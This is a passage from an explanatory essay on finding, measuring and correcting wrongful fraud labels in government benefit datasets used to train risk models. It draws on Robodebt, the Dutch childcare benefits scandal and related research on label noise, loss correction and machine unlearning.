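| Finding | Overpaid €640 for March. Nobody decided whether this was fraud, a mistake or an official error. |
| Reason for selection | Her reported income differed from her employer's payroll figure. |
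| Who decided | A caseworker, who was free to leave the benefit unchanged. |
| Legal basis | The rule in force that March, which counts wages in the month a person earned them. |
| Evidence held | The payroll figure, which gives the month of payment. No payslips. |
| Contact | One letter, to a flat she had left in January. No reply and no reminder. |
| Appeal | Successful, because February's wages had arrived late. |
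| Later corrections | The finance department cancelled the debt. |
| Copies | One training set and the table of past debts. |

The agency's database showed only a closed check with the outcome "incorrect". With this fuller record, an analyst could see the problem even if Anna had never appealed. The law depends on when she earned the wages, but the only evidence shows when she was paid. The agency settled the question by treating her failure to reply as confirmation, though she probably never saw the letter. The analyst could then search for every other case selected by the payroll comparison in which the person had not replied and the agency had no other evidence.

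If software made the decision, the record should name the rule and its version. If a person did, it should show what they looked at and whether they could disagree, because the person named may only have typed in the data. It should also give the legal basis, with a date and the precise provision, so that if a court later rejects the agency's reading of that provision, staff can find every determination that relied on it. Australian officials had to do this by hand after Robodebt.

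The appeal entry should state whether the person won because of new documents or because the agency had misread documents it already had. The list of copies matters because a correction in one system may never reach the others, and because a copy can look like independent confirmation, as with the Dutch "1x1" marks.

Agencies should add new entries to the old ones instead of overwriting them. Someone who saw only the final balance of Deanna Amato's Robodebt account would not know that a quality check had reduced the debt but missed the main error.

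Even a complete record cannot prove that a finding is true. An officer can hold all the right payslips and still misread them.

### Existing documentation and lineage tools

Some existing standards cover parts of this record. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first published in 2018, lists questions for dataset creators, including how they collected the data and whether it contains errors. The answers describe the dataset as a whole, so an agency could truthfully write that its labels came from caseworkers and that some are wrong without telling an analyst which ones.

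Lineage tools follow data from one system to another. OpenLineage is an open standard for recording which datasets a program read and produced. An agency could use it to find the training sets whose labels came from its table of checks, and fill in the list of copies. But these tools generally follow whole tables or columns, so they would not show that one row depends on an unanswered letter.

PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, is more flexible. It can describe a piece of data as small as a single finding, along with the activity that produced it and the person or software responsible. An agency could store Anna's record in this format, but it would have to define its own fields for evidence, law and contact.

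### Why appeals cannot give the error rate

Agencies already record appeals, but these records can reveal little about the error rate because many people never appeal. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a Dutch file study, includes 100 cases in which the agency stopped someone's childcare benefit after the model had selected them. Thirty of these people objected or asked for a revision, and the agency accepted 21 of the requests and rejected nine. The other 70 cases have no appeal outcome.

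If the agency was right each time, at least 21 of the 100 original decisions were wrong and at least nine were correct. The other 70 people never asked, so their decisions could all have been correct or all wrong. The total number of wrong decisions could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 91. In general, if *s* challenges succeed and *f* fail among *n* decisions,

s ≤ wrong decisions ≤ n − f

The table applies this to several groups from the study, with 100 cases in each.

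| Group | Challenged | Successful | Possible number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefit stopped, selected by the model | 30 | 21 | 21 to 91 |
| Childcare benefit stopped, other checks | 16 | 10 | 10 to 94 |
| Childcare benefit reduced by 45 percent or more, selected by the model | 16 | 11 | 11 to 95 |
| Childcare benefit reduced by less than 45 percent, selected by the model | 4 | 1 | 1 to 97 |
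| Housing benefit stopped, selected by the model | 13 | 7 | 7 to 94 |

Challenges succeeded at similar rates in the first two groups, 70 and 63 percent, but people in the first group made almost twice as many. The number of successful challenges per 100 decisions therefore depends heavily on how many people bring one. An agency that made decisions harder to challenge could appear to be making fewer mistakes.

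If the 70 people who did not object had equally good cases, the error rate would be 70 percent. That might be too high, because people with strong cases have more reason to object, and someone with no childcare costs has nothing to gain. It might also be too low, because 88 people in this group had not fully answered the agency's request for documents, and anyone who never received the request may not have received the decision either.

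The number of false labels could fall outside the range of 21 to 91. An objection can succeed because the person sends new papers. If these show that the person was entitled to the full benefit all along, the original label was false, although the employee may have had no way of knowing. But if they prove only part of the claim, the agency may restore some of the money even though the label "incorrect" is still accurate, so the number could be below 21. It could be above 91 if the agency wrongly rejected some of the nine failed objections, which is plausible given how strictly it applied the rules until the end of 2019.

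Appeal records do not include every correction. In 22 of the same 100 files, a separate process later raised the person's entitlement. The study does not report why, or how many of these files also had objections, so some of the increases may not have corrected an error in the original decision.

Court cases cover even fewer people. The Dutch model's selections led to about 3,700 objections but only 334 court appeals. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 American court dockets about disability, unemployment and food benefits. In these cases, outcomes departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or a system's limits distorted the legal rules as they were translated into code. Such cases are good evidence of how systems fail and can suggest which findings to examine, but they cannot establish the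 error rate among people who never sued. In Michigan, the agency later reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

### Deciding a random sample again

*Re-adjudication* means deciding a past case again, using full evidence and the correct law. If the agency picks the cases at random, people have the same chance of a review whether or not they complained.

Suppose a training set contains 20,000 claims labelled "incorrect". The agency picks 400 at random, and reviewers conclude that 120 of the labels are wrong, or 30 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

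1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. The true share is therefore probably between 25.5 and 34.5 percent, which means 5,100 to 6,900 false labels. The margin would be almost the same if the training set had 200,000 such claims, because it depends mainly on the size of the sample. To halve it, the agency would have to review 1,600 cases.

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A *stratified* sample avoids this by drawing a set number of cases from each group. It is often most useful to group cases by the rule that decided them, because cases decided by the same rule may all share the same error, but period and type of claimant matter too. The table splits the 400 cases by whether the claimant had recently moved.

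| | Recent movers | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 20,000 findings | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Cases reviewed | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Labels found wrong | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Estimated error rate | 55% ± 10 points | 22% ± 5 points | 30% ± 4.5 points |

The agency could reduce the margin of error on the movers' rate to about 7 percentage points by reviewing 200 cases from each group. Movers would then make up half the sample but only a quarter of all cases, so the agency would have to weight each group by its real share to estimate the overall rate. If reviewers found 110 wrong labels among the movers and 43 among the others, the unweighted rate would be 38 percent, while the weighted rate would be 0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 21.5, or about 30 percent.

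Like the reversal rate for MiDAS, this rate is a share of the findings, so it cannot be used as *b* in the noise formula. If the agency has a million claimants, 6,000 false findings would affect only about 0.6 percent of innocent claimants.

The original result could influence reviewers, so someone else has to remove the decision letter and any later demands for payment from the file before they see it. The agency should include claims it closed as "correct" in the sample, because if every claim was marked "incorrect", reviewers will know the original result. The claims closed as "correct" would also help the agency estimate how many violations its checks missed, but not how many there were among people it never checked.

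The reviewers also need written criteria. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, describe a review of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which researchers use to test software that sorts documents into categories such as letters, memos and invoices. Nobody had published definitions of the 16 categories, so Larson and Leach had to write them before they could measure the errors. They found that about 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. The best model had reportedly matched the labels 98.8 percent of the time, so it must have reproduced many of the errors.

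Reviewers also need new evidence. If they had only Anna's old file, they would find the same payroll figure and missing reply, and might reach the same wrong conclusion. They should be able to ask employers and banks for records, as the Australian department eventually did in Amato's case, and they should try to reach the claimant at a current address. Two reviewers could decide some of the cases independently to measure how often reviewers disagree.

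The Dutch file study had several of these features. It took the same number of files per year from the model's cases and the comparison cases, and used employees who had never handled applications from the model. It mainly lacked a judgment on whether each decision was right.

### Missing files and changed law

The Dutch agency did not judge the files because the law and the available information may have changed. These difficulties make re-adjudication less precise, but it is still useful.

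Reviewers can put cases with too little evidence in a separate category. If they find 120 of the 400 labels wrong and 220 right, and cannot decide the other 60, the error rate in the sample is between 30 percent (if all 60 are right) and 45 percent (if all 60 are wrong). Dropping the undecided cases would give about 35 percent, but this assumes that they resemble the others. They may not, because an agency that loses someone's papers may also have decided the case without them.

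The Dutch files may have been complete enough for reviewers to try tracing the labels. Employees found an account of how the agency had handled the case in 561 of the 600 childcare files from the model and 582 of the 600 housing files. These accounts could help reviewers see which documents to request, though they are not the underlying evidence.

When the law has changed, reviewers should apply the law that governed the period in question. A parent who broke a rule in 2014 still broke it, even if parliament repealed the rule in 2020. But if a court ruling explains what an existing law already required, it also applies to earlier periods. The judgments against Robodebt did not introduce a new rule on income averaging, so reviewers should apply them to debts from before 2019 as well.

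The agency should also record whether the finding would stand under today's law, because a label that was correct at the time can still train a new model to flag the wrong cases.

### How software searches for wrong labels

Re-adjudication is slow, so researchers have developed ways to pick out suspicious labels automatically. One of the best known is *confident learning*, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues introduced. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe how it works. Applied to claims labelled "correct" or "incorrect", the steps are:

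1. Split the claims into several parts and train a model on all but one of them. Use this model to score the part it has not seen, then repeat until every claim has a score.
2. For each label, calculate a threshold. If claims labelled "correct" receive an average probability of 95 percent for "correct", the threshold for that label is 95 percent.
3. Look for claims that pass the threshold for the opposite label. A claim labelled "incorrect" would qualify if the model gave it a 97 percent chance of being correct.
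4. Count these claims and scale the counts up to the full dataset, since some claims pass neither threshold. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. Flag the most suspicious claims for a person to review.

*Influence methods* estimate how much each training case affected the model. *Self-influence* measures how much training on a case improves the model's prediction for that case. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), correctly labelled cases usually have little self-influence because the model can learn their labels from similar cases. Wrongly labelled cases often have a lot because the model has to adjust specifically to fit them.

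These methods can work well. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Given one wrong label and one right label picked at random, the method rated the wrong one as more suspicious at least 96.7 percent of the time. Its estimates of the error rate were between 70 and 101 percent of the true rate. It was less reliable on a similar collection with 100 categories, where it flagged 4.6 percent of the labels even when no errors had been added.

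Results for other data are much weaker. Pickler and colleagues let each method flag as many cases as there were wrong labels, so a perfect method would have missed none. The table shows the share of wrong labels missed by one version of confident learning and by the researchers' preferred method, which averages a model's predictions throughout training.

| Data | Type of error | Labels that were wrong | Missed by confident learning | Missed by the averaging method |
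|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 categories | Random | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Photographs, 100 categories | Always the same wrong category | 20% | 63% | 18% |
| Photographs, 10 categories | Human mistakes | 9% | 37% | 23% |
| Food photographs from the web | Real errors | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| Credit fraud records | Random | 20% | 36% | 11% |

The first two rows use the same photographs and the same number of errors. When the researchers replaced labels with random ones, confident learning found most of the errors. When they always replaced a category with the same wrong one, it missed well over half. Two other versions of confident learning missed between 38 and 45 percent of the errors in both cases.

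*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which confident learning's results varied considerably with the dataset and the kind of error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared several methods for finding errors in labelled photographs and found that all performed worse on real errors than earlier tests with artificial ones had suggested.

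The tobacco documents are an especially useful test because people had reviewed every label. Of the 40,000 labels in the test set, 11.8 percent were wrong or doubtful. When Larson and Leach applied confident learning to the predictions of eleven models, they got estimates of only 2 to 6 percent. The method found between 10.5 and 22.8 percent of the bad labels, depending on the model, and the most accurate model found the fewest. About half of the method's flags were mistaken.

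### Why consistent errors escape detection

All these methods flag labels that do not fit the pattern in the rest of the data. They can catch a single false label when many similar claimants are labelled correctly. But if a faulty payroll rule marks 100 honest shift workers "incorrect" because their wages arrived late, the model learns the rule and predicts the false labels, so the methods flag none of them.

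The result can be even worse if a few people cleared their names. Suppose two of the 100 found their payslips, and the agency marked their cases "correct". Those two labels are the only accurate ones in the group and also the most unusual. An analyst who trusted the software might remove them or change them to "incorrect".

In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that when many similar cases have the same label, that label is correct and any exception is a mistake. That assumption is sensible if errors are scattered, but not if one rule decided all the cases. They also warn that rare cases, which carry useful information about small groups, can look like mistakes.

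Influence methods have the same weakness, because a hundred identical errors support each other as well as a hundred correct labels would. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that self-influence can identify wrong labels partly because randomly chosen errors differ from one another. Its experiments and those in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* changed 10 percent of the labels at random. Good results in such tests are little evidence that these methods would detect a false finding that an agency has repeated thousands of times.

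Similarly, across the whole tobacco collection, Larson and Leach corrected 3,878 labels from "letter" to another category, and 3,253 of those documents were memos. A model trained on so many memos labelled as letters could learn to make the same mistake. In the test documents, confident learning found only 12 percent of the wrong labels among documents labelled as letters. The mislabelled memos could explain this low rate, but Larson and Leach did not test that.

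An agency can still use these methods to find isolated mistakes and review them first, but a short list of flags doesn't show that most of its labels are right. The provenance record is a better starting point for finding consistent errors, because an analyst can group the findings by rule and have reviewers check a few from each group.

Another option is to train a separate model on cases that auditors have already checked. *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance* (Young, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2022) did this with 16 years of US Department of Labor audits. Its seven models tried to predict whether a state had paid a claimant too much, too little or the right amount. All of them were relatively poor at finding underpayments, which include claims that a state had wrongly denied. Giving underpayments more weight in training helped the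 best model find more of them, but also led it to make more mistakes on other claims. This weakness is particularly important for an agency looking for people it had wrongly penalised, since a model that mainly finds overpayments would send reviewers to cases where claimants had received too much.

### How much error would change a fairness audit

An agency may want to know whether its labels are good enough before it pays for a large review. It can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to change a particular conclusion.

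In their study of reoffending tools, Fogliato and colleagues use α for the share of a group with a hidden offence, meaning a new offence that did not lead to an arrest. They choose a value for α and work out the best and worst results that any pattern of hidden offences could produce. To keep the main analysis simple, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records of Black defendants are correct, so only white defendants can have hidden offences.

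The scores of one of the tools, COMPAS, appeared equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants when judged by arrests. If 4 percent of white defendants had a hidden offence, that conclusion could fail for some patterns of error, and at 7 percent it would fail for every pattern. In a stricter test that compared defendants at each score level, 20 hidden offences were enough to reverse the conclusion if all of them involved white defendants who scored 8 out of 10.

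The analysis can also weaken a finding of bias. A tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend. But the tool could have been well calibrated if about 7 percent of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

The ranges become very wide as the possible error grows. Fogliato and colleagues measured how well COMPAS ranked white defendants, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recorded result was 0.69. If 5 percent of these defendants had a hidden offence, the true result could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and at 12 percent it could be from 0.51 to 0.84. The ends of these ranges are unlikely, because they require all the hidden offences to fall among the people with the highest or lowest scores. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023)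 notes that the method relies on a limited set of test datasets, which may not represent other kinds of label error.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to wrongful determinations, where the record shows a violation that never happened. Suppose an audit compares a model's flags with the violations recorded for 1,000 recent movers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violation on record | 60 | 40 |
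| No violation on record | 90 | 810 |

According to these records, the model flagged 90 of 900 innocent movers, or 10 percent. If the rate for settled claimants is also 10 percent and their records are accurate, the model looks fair on this measure. Now suppose *d* of the movers' 100 recorded violations are false, and the model flagged *j* of those people. The true share of innocent movers it flagged is

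(90 + j) / (900 + d)

The agency might decide that it would be unacceptable to flag innocent movers 25 percent more often than innocent settled claimants, which would mean flagging 12.5 percent of innocent movers. If the model flagged everyone with a false finding, 26 false findings would be enough to reach that rate. If it flagged them at the same 60 percent rate as other people with a recorded violation, nearly half of the 100 findings would have to be false.

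In the earlier sample, reviewers found that 55 percent of the movers' findings were false. At that level, the true rate would be between 11 and 15.2 percent, depending on whom the model flagged. The agency could narrow this range by checking which of the people with false findings the model flagged, since it would already have the reviewers' answers and the model's scores.

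## How to correct, remove or replace wrongful labels

An agency that finds errors in its training data can change the labels, adjust the training to account for the errors, or leave out the affected records. To change a label, it needs to know the truth about that case. Adjusting the training requires only error rates, and leaving records out requires only a good reason to distrust their source. But an agency that knows less is more likely to discard sound data along with the bad, and none of these remedies corrects findings that staff have already copied into other systems.

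### Changing labels one case at a time

*Relabelling* means replacing a wrong label with the right one. In Anna's case this is easy, because the appeals unit has a ruling that she received the correct amount. The analyst changes her 1 to a 0 and deletes the €640 from the table of past debts.

Most people have no ruling, so the agency has to decide their cases again. If 20,000 findings take two hours each, that is 40,000 hours of work, or about 25 full-time employees for a year. Consistent errors can take much less work to fix. If the agency later obtains payroll files that show the month in which people earned their wages, a program could recalculate every finding that came from the payroll comparison, including those of people who never replied. This only works if the missing information exists somewhere. No program could have worked out Ben's fortnightly pay from the Australian tax data,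 for example.

Some cases will remain undecided, like those of the Michigan claimants whose employers supplied no weekly wages. The analyst should not label these cases 0, but can leave them out or give them a fractional label. For example, if reviewers confirmed 70 percent of comparable findings, an undecided one could be labeled 0.7. This again assumes that undecided cases resemble decided ones.

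Relabeling only the findings that people challenged successfully can increase the relative disparity between groups' scores, even though it makes the labels more accurate. In the example of 10,000 settled claimants and 10,000 recent movers, 2 percent of each group had committed a violation, and the agency had wrongly accused 98 settled claimants and 490 movers. If half of the wrongly accused settled claimants win an appeal but only a tenth of the movers do, because many never receive the decision, each group loses 49 false labels. The settled claimants' score then falls from 2.6 to 2.1 percent and the movers' from 6.5 to 6.0 percent. Movers scored two and a half times as high as settled claimants before the correction and score almost three times as high after it.

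### Correcting the loss

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to train a model on data with wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong. The method adjusts the *loss*, the penalty for each case where the model's score differs from the label. Training searches for the weights that minimize the average loss.

Let *t* be the model's score for a case, ℓ(t, 1) the ordinary loss if the label is "violation" and ℓ(t, 0) the ordinary loss if it is "no violation". As before, *a* is the share of real violations that the agency recorded as clean, and *b* is the share of innocent cases that it recorded as violations. The corrected loss for a recorded violation is

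[(1 − b) × ℓ(t, 1) − a × ℓ(t, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

and for a clean record it is

[(1 − a) × ℓ(t, 0) − b × ℓ(t, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

Take a mover to whom the model gives a score of 10 percent, with a at 20 percent and b at 5 percent. If the loss is the squared difference between score and label, the ordinary loss is 0.9² = 0.81 for a recorded violation and 0.1² = 0.01 for a clean record. The corrected losses are

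(0.95 × 0.81 − 0.20 × 0.01) / 0.75 ≈ 1.023

(0.80 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.81) / 0.75 ≈ −0.043

The correction raises the penalty for disagreeing with a recorded violation, but it accounts for false findings only when averaged over many people. Out of 100 innocent movers with this score, 95 have a clean record and contribute −0.043 each, while five have a false finding and contribute 1.023 each. The average is 0.01, the same loss they would have had with the right labels. The same calculation for real violators gives 0.81. With enough data, a model trained on corrected losses therefore ends up close to one trained on the right labels.

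Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies chance fluctuations in the data. When a and b add up to 0.9, the correction multiplies these fluctuations by ten, so the agency would need far more cases to get a stable result. Among people in Ben and Carla's position, Robodebt's averaging made the sum exactly 1, so the formula would require dividing by zero, and no statistical correction can recover the information those labels lack.

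### When error rates differ between people

The method assumes that a and b are the same for everyone with the same true outcome. An agency that knows only its average error rates may make matters worse by using it. In the movers example, b is 1 percent for settled claimants and 5 percent for movers, so the average is 3 percent. The table compares the scores the model would learn.

| Treatment of the labels | Settled claimants | Recent movers |
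|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Relabelling after successful appeals only | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Loss correction with average rates | 0% | 4.5% |
| Loss correction with each group's own rates | 2% | 2% |
| *True share of violations* | *2%* | *2%* |

With average rates, the correction subtracts too much from the settled claimants and too little from the movers. The formula puts the settled claimants at −0.5 percent, and a model that cannot produce negative scores scores them at zero. The gap between the groups grows from 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points because dividing by 0.77 enlarges every difference in the recorded rates, including those caused by the agency's mistakes.

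Using each group's own rates solves this, but the agency has to know them very precisely when violations are rare. If b is 5 percent for movers but the agency believes it is 4 percent, the corrected score will be 3.3 percent. If the agency believes it is 6 percent, the score will be 0.7 percent. A mistake of one percentage point in b, in either direction, therefore changes the score by about two-thirds of its true value.

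To estimate a and b for movers, an agency would need a re-adjudicated sample of their findings and a random sample of movers it never suspected. The rates may also vary among movers. Those who gave the agency their new address probably have few false findings, so a correction based on the average mover would be wrong for them too. Loss correction looks most useful for scattered errors, such as typing mistakes, whose rates an agency can measure once and apply to everyone.

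### Barring a source from training

When an agency knows that a source of findings is bad but has no reliable error rate for it, the agency can *quarantine* the source, which means excluding its determinations from training data. A court ruling against a calculation method would be enough to justify a quarantine.

A quarantine should cover every case that came through the faulty process, whatever the outcome. Suppose staff checked 1,000 shift workers because of the faulty payroll comparison and marked 300 claims "incorrect", 200 of them wrongly, and 700 "correct". The true rate of violations is 10 percent, but a model trained on all 1,000 cases would learn a rate of 30 percent. If the agency removes only the 300 "incorrect" findings, all the remaining shift workers are labelled "correct", and the model learns that shift workers never break the rules. It would then miss real violations like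 the 100 that staff found.

Removing wrongly labelled cases reduces the training set's coverage. If the payroll comparison was the main reason anyone checked shift workers, few of them will be left. The model will still score them, based on how closely they resemble salaried employees and pensioners, and the agency will have little data to test those scores. Removal may still be better than keeping the bad labels, as it was in most of the tests by Ceccon and colleagues. A better solution is to add a random control sample of shift workers, checked against payslips that show when they earned the money.

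A quarantine should be defined by the rule or process that produced the findings, which requires the provenance records described earlier. For instance, a quarantine of MiDAS's automated fraud findings would leave investigators' findings in the training data, although the agency also reversed many of those. The quarantine should also cover the features and the held-out test set. Otherwise an excluded finding could re-enter the data as a "previous benefit debt" feature, or a model that had stopped copying the old errors could fail a test that still contained them.

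Quarantine keeps the old records out of training without deleting them. People may need them to claim compensation, and reviewers may need them to establish what happened. An agency that erases them also can't relabel them later.

### Models that are already in use

Correcting the training data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The simplest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch. For a model built on tens of thousands of claims, the computing should take hours at most, though testing and approving the new version will take longer. The agency can also run both versions on past claims and compare the results. If the old version selected someone for a check and the new one would not, that person's case is a good candidate for re-adjudication, because the faulty labels may have caused the check.

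Retraining a very large model is expensive, so researchers have developed *machine unlearning*, which alters a trained model to remove the influence of certain examples. Much of this work began with privacy, where the developer knows exactly whose data to remove, but an agency usually knows only some of the wrongful determinations in its training set. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *corrective unlearning* and reports that most existing methods worked only when developers had identified most of the corrupted data.

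Retraining without the known bad examples had the same weakness, because the model could relearn the pattern from the bad examples that remained. In the movers example, if the agency deleted the 49 false findings that people had overturned and retrained the model, movers would still score about 6 percent.

Later results are mixed. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models after deliberately corrupting their training data. The methods failed to remove the effects, even with a fairly large computing budget. *A Cognac Shot to Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with models that learn from networks of linked items. Its method removed the effect of corrupted data when only 5 percent of that data had been identified, and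 did better than retraining without the identified examples.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why results differ so much. It sorts unlearning problems by how much of the bad data the developer has found and by how regular the errors are, from unrelated examples to a shared pattern. Earlier methods failed predictably outside the kind of problem they were designed for. The paper's own method channels the corrupted data into extra neurons and then switches these off. It performed well across the whole range of image tests.

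A faulty payroll rule would produce very regular errors, and if only a handful of appeals had succeeded, most of those errors would be undiscovered. Corrective unlearning could help an agency most in this situation, but it could also remove too much. To generalise from a few overturned findings to thousands of others, a method has to weaken whatever those cases have in common. If Ben's debt is false and Carla's is real, but their records are identical, the method cannot remove the influence of one record without removing that of the other. The experiments on corrective unlearning used images and other research data, so they are weak evidence about benefit records. An agency with a small model has little reason to use unlearning when it can relabel or quarantine the data and retrain.

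### Copies that retraining does not reach

Retraining changes future scores, but an old score may already have led to a debt, an entry on a watch list or a note in another authority's file. Even perfect retraining of the Dutch model would not have removed the old scores that the agency was still using for joint inspections, or the "1x1" marks in the debt collection system.

In 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën described a government-wide plan to trace such copies. Public bodies would first list where they used nationality data, then examine whether the risk models they found had used it unlawfully or improperly, and finally correct or erase data about individuals that were based on those models. The last step is the difficult one because it requires a record of which entries came from a score, and many systems store the entry without its origin. The plan also started from the unlawful use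 of nationality, so it would not have covered a false finding in a model that did not use nationality.

Some consequences are decisions made by other authorities. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the Dutch government had promised to reassess the files of all children taken into care in connection with the benefits scandal, but that in September 2026 these reviews were not going ahead for the time being. About 300 of the children later gave parliament a letter asking for this reassessment. In early December, EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reported that thousands of children still did not know the exact grounds for their removal, although a university had been ready for years to investigate.

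Without such a review, it is hard to tell how much a wrongful debt contributed to any one child's removal. The family might have had serious problems anyway, or the debt might have caused them. If a care file describes the parents as fraudsters or as unable to manage money, that description will remain after the benefits agency corrects its own database. It could become a label or a feature if a child protection service trained a model on its files.

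### How the Dutch agency replaced its model

When the Dutch benefits agency began work on a successor to its old risk classification model in 2020, it set aside all the earlier examples of correct and incorrect applications. It concluded that it needed a fresh start and that reusing the examples was undesirable. The agency did not explain why in its letter to parliament. Setting the examples aside meant that the agency did not have to find out which ones were wrong, but it also left no examples for training the new model.

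The successor, now called IGB-huur, therefore uses fixed criteria, which the agency calls indicators, and does not learn. It covers only housing benefit. Anyone who meets at least one criterion can be selected for a manual check. The Ministerie van Financiën gave the example of a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the applicant does not know what to enter. The criteria have no variable weights, and past cases do not determine their thresholds. Unlike under the old model, employees know why an application was selected, and they tell the applicant.

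Development took about five years. In the meantime, the agency could check housing benefit before the final award only by random sampling, according to internal memos that accompany the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025).

According to the memos, some of the criteria follow from the law. For example, a person who owns their home has no right to housing benefit. Other criteria came from conversations with the employees who handled applications, and drew partly on past experience. These employees had noticed that people often misunderstood service charges, and suspected that applicants who entered the rent several times might be testing which figure produced the highest benefit. Another criterion was a rent at or just below the legal maximum (€879.66 in 2024). The memos suggest that an applicant might have chosen such a figure deliberately, or might have thought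 that the maximum was the amount to fill in.

The agency had discarded the old labels but kept some of the beliefs its staff had formed while producing similar ones. This is how an investigator who has seen many cases like Anna's comes to distrust hospitality workers. A fixed criterion is at least easy to read and test by itself, unlike many weights in a trained model. But the agency had not analysed the criteria quantitatively before its second pilot.

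### What the pilots measured

The first pilot ran from April to December 2021. The ministry told parliament that the pilot would cover 500 applications, but staff handled only 150, according to a 2024 memo. Applicants appreciated the phone calls, and the criteria seemed right to employees. Selection by criteria also appeared more effective than random selection, although the agency thought the next pilot would have to establish this. Payments continued during the check, so a slow check could increase the amount someone had to repay.

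Before the second pilot, officials considered three ways to run it:

- They could check the selected applications and change the benefit where necessary. This would test the whole process, but if the selection later proved discriminatory, people would already have lost money because of it.
- They could check the applications and leave the benefit alone. Nobody would lose money, but the agency would knowingly pay some people too much, and would ask for documents without acting on them.
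- They could select applications without checking them. This would show which groups the criteria picked out, but not whether their applications contained more errors.

Any agency that wants fresh labels faces a similar choice. Officials recommended the first option with an evaluation halfway through, and the state secretary allowed the pilot to start on that basis. When the halfway results raised concerns, the agency decided to postpone the final award for everyone in the pilot, so it could still undo corrections if the selection turned out to be unlawful.

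The second pilot covered 2,400 applications. The agency used the criteria to select two-thirds of them and drew the rest at random. The halfway evaluation looked at applications selected using the criteria in the first three of seven monthly rounds. Younger people, single people without children, people whose rent was high for their income and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

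| Nationality | All housing benefit recipients | Selected by the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 86% | 76% |
| Other EU country | 5% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 14% |

These figures imply that people without Dutch nationality were almost twice as likely to be selected as people with it. For the old model, the equivalent figure for housing benefit was about six times. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different years, but it suggests that the fixed criteria selected less unevenly. A difference remained even though none of the criteria referred to nationality. The agency could not yet tell whether the over-representation was disproportionate, because it had too little data and no clear standard for deciding.

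By May 2025 the agency had cut the nine criteria to two. One selects people who appear to own the home for which they claim rent support. The other selects people who have a relationship with someone at the same address but have not included that person in their household, such as two adults in a blended family. Two criteria about large differences in the reported rent were still under analysis and might return. The agency dropped the other five because it either could not establish that they worked or no longer considered them useful after changes to the benefit in 2026. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament on 19 May 2025 that the model would go into use on 1 June.

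The agency called a criterion effective if the applications it selected led to a change in benefit more often than randomly selected ones did. Both remaining criteria passed, but neither the memos nor the letter to parliament gives the hit rates, so the criteria may find errors only slightly more often than random selection does, or many times as often. The definition also counts any adjustment, so a criterion could pass by finding people who received too little, which is a good reason to contact them but not a sign of abuse.

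The bias test result is similarly vague. According to the memo, the two criteria show no "unexpected" bias, and the letter states that they do not select groups more often in a way that is unfair or has no objective explanation. Both descriptions allow for differences that the agency expected or could explain, and neither document gives figures by nationality for the final version.

The sample was also small for this purpose. If the 1,600 applications had been spread evenly across nine criteria, each criterion would have had about 178, roughly 43 of them from people without Dutch nationality. If 20 percent of those 43 led to a changed benefit, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. A test of that size could miss a fairly large difference between groups.

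The agency still determines the outcomes itself. If employees treat a missing document as an error, the random applications will contain these wrongful labels too, and a criterion that selects people who struggle with paperwork will look effective. This matters less for home ownership, which the agency can check against property records, than for whether two people at one address count as partners. The new way of working may help more than the new criteria, because an employee who phones the applicant and explains the reason for the check is more likely to learn that a letter got lost than one who waits for a reply.

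Dienst Toeslagen continues to draw some applications at random alongside those the model selects, so it can keep comparing results and testing for over-representation. It has also adopted a policy that requires regular bias tests and prohibits basing decisions with legal consequences on complex self-learning systems. If the agency trains a model again, the random cases will be its best source of labels, provided that staff record how they reached each outcome.

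### Why compensation records also contain errors

The Dutch recovery operation shows that government compensation can be an unreliable basis for changing people's labels to "correct". An analyst might use this method when re-adjudicating thousands of cases is not feasible.

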